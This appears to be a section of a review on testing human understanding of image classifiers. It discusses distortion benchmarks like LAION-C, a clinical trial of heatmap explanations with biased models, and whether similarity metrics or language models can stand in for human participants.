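*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that networks do not necessarily handle unfamiliar images worse than people do. Li and colleagues observed that a common robustness test, which adds blur, noise and similar damage to ImageNet photographs, has become less useful because models now train on enormous collections of web images, where blurry photographs are common. They therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs, one covers it with stickers, and the others cut it into bent vertical lines, overlay geometric shapes, shift its segments and colours, or alternate bright and dark squares.

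The study tested 58 vision models and 19 students, and the students completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. Each student saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to pick one of 16 categories, such as bird, boat or chair. The best model did far better than the best person on images distorted with stickers, geometric shapes, or bright and dark squares. On the other three distortions they performed about equally, although people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

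The contest slightly favoured the machines, since the best of 58 machines faced the best of 19 people, and people might have done better without time pressure. Still, the result rules out a general claim that people cope with strange images and networks don't. Tousi, Shayanfar and Mur (2025) similarly found that vision-language models outperformed people on heavily covered photographs, while most models trained on images alone did much worse as more of the picture disappeared. These results probably differ from those of the silhouette study because a photograph under stickers still has patches of real fur and colour, which networks use well, while a silhouette has none.

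Li and colleagues' more important finding for tests of understanding is that error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, measured with the same kappa that Geirhos and colleagues use. If a person and a model are each right on 60% of the images, they would be both right or both wrong on 52% of them with a kappa of 0, and on 71% with a kappa of 0.4. So the score people get by assuming the model sees as they do would depend heavily on which model the researchers picked.

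One large vision transformer shows how much a benchmark can conceal. Li and colleagues tested it before and after extra training on distorted images:

| | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted ImageNet photographs | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

These accuracies are also the scores a participant would get by always naming the true category. On undistorted photographs, that participant would predict over 99% of either version's decisions, and an explanation could barely improve on that. A study that used only these photographs would find both versions equally well understood. On the stickers, the same strategy would predict a quarter of one version's decisions and two thirds of the other's. Li and colleagues suspect that the extra training taught the model to use cues that people do not use, and a participant would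 need to learn those cues to predict its decisions.

### Lay participants and specialists

Most of the experiments so far recruited lay people online, but the people who most need to understand a classifier are often specialists. An expert may know about neural networks or about the subject being classified. Knowing about neural networks seems to make little difference. Borowski and colleagues' experts did no better than lay people at predicting single units, and the 11 machine learning experts in Nguyen and colleagues' study broadly matched the lay results on ImageNet.

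Knowing about the pictured objects could help or hurt participants' understanding of a model's decisions. A radiologist who sees a heatmap highlighting a patient's shoulder knows that the shoulder has nothing to do with pneumonia, while a lay participant may not. But specialists also have firm opinions. Yang and colleagues' participants were worse at predicting the classifier's errors when they knew the categories well.

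Medical studies usually test whether an explanation improves diagnosis. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study in *JAMA*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw some AI predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, predict pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the X-rays.

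| | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps added 1.5 points when the model was sound and recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost when it was biased. The 95% confidence intervals with and without heatmaps overlap widely, so neither difference is good evidence of a benefit. Despite their medical training, these clinicians could not use the heatmaps to recognize a bad model. Kim and colleagues' lay participants had much the same trouble with bird images, which is some evidence that the problem extends across different users and kinds of images.

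However, this study is not a clean test of whether the findings extend to other users. The clinicians were generalists in hospital medicine, and radiologists might read the heatmaps better. The task also changed, since the clinicians had to find the correct diagnosis rather than predict the model's output. To separate the effect of the users from that of the task, a study would have to give lay people and clinicians the same X-rays and classifier, and ask both groups to make diagnoses and predict the classifier's output. Lay people would presumably diagnose poorly, but comparing their predictions with the clinicians' would show how much understanding the classifier depends on medical knowledge.

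### Can a program stand in for the participants?

Sampling more images, networks and datasets quickly becomes expensive if people have to answer every question. Researchers have tried three kinds of automatic substitute.

Heatmap metrics require the fewest resources, but Poché and colleagues point out that they evaluate the explanation without accounting for the person who has to learn from it. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, these metrics hardly predicted how well people performed.

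In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel proposed a closer imitation of the human experiment for single units. They kept the two-image forced choice but replaced the participant with a program that measures how alike two images look to people. A unit gets a high score if the strongly activating query image resembles the strong reference images more than the other query does. The scores correlated well with existing human results, and units the program rated as easy or hard also proved so for people in a new experiment.

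This let them examine more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate models tended to have units that were harder to understand, a trend that the nine networks tested on people had been too few to reveal. But the program can only compare how images look, so it can stand in for people in a task where they do the same. There is little reason to expect it to predict who would succeed at covering part of a photograph, or at judging images that activate a unit only moderately.

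Language models are the most flexible substitute because they can read an explanation and predict a decision much as a participant would. In a study by Poché and colleagues, language models matched more than 70% of some text classifiers' decisions without any explanation. Adding explanations produced small gains with three of the four language models, and those three gave the same prediction about 85% of the time. The pattern reversed with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

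The content of the explanations hardly seemed to matter. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the label. Both methods had the same average score on that group of professions, 0.712. On film reviews, the language models' answers matched the true label almost every time, whatever they were shown. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

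Poché and colleagues conclude that the language models mostly solve the classification task themselves and that explanations change few of their answers. They add that this does not prove the explanations go unused. The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the task was hard to solve directly. They recommend including extra errors by the classifier, using several language models, and adding a baseline that only leaks the label.

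A vision-language model would probably take the same shortcut with photographs, since it can name the dog. People take this shortcut too, so the model could still stand in for them if an explanation that raises their scores also raises the model's by a similar amount on the same images. The small study of Gemma and 16 people, on branches and water, compared only their overall scores.

A substitute can be useful even if it replaces only some of the testing with people. The hound team could run a program on thousands of photographs, test people on a random 20 of them, and use the difference between the program's and people's gains on those 20 to correct the program's average. If the program's gains correlate at $r$ with people's gains across photographs, the best version of this correction multiplies the 2.2-point floor by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The table excludes the noise in people's answers.

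| Correlation between the program's gains and people's | Lowest possible standard error with 20 photographs | Photographs needed for the same precision without the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 points | 21 |
| 0.62 | 1.8 points | 32 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 points | 105 |

A correlation of 0.2 between the program's results and people's, near the top of the range for heatmap metrics, would help the team as much as testing people on one extra photograph. At 0.62, Gemma's figure for overall scores, the program would save the team 12 photographs, which the team could test on people at little cost. The program would be worth the trouble only if its results tracked people's gains very closely. The team would also have to check the correlation again for each new kind of image, because a program whose results match people's on dog portraits may not match them on silhouettes or X-rays.
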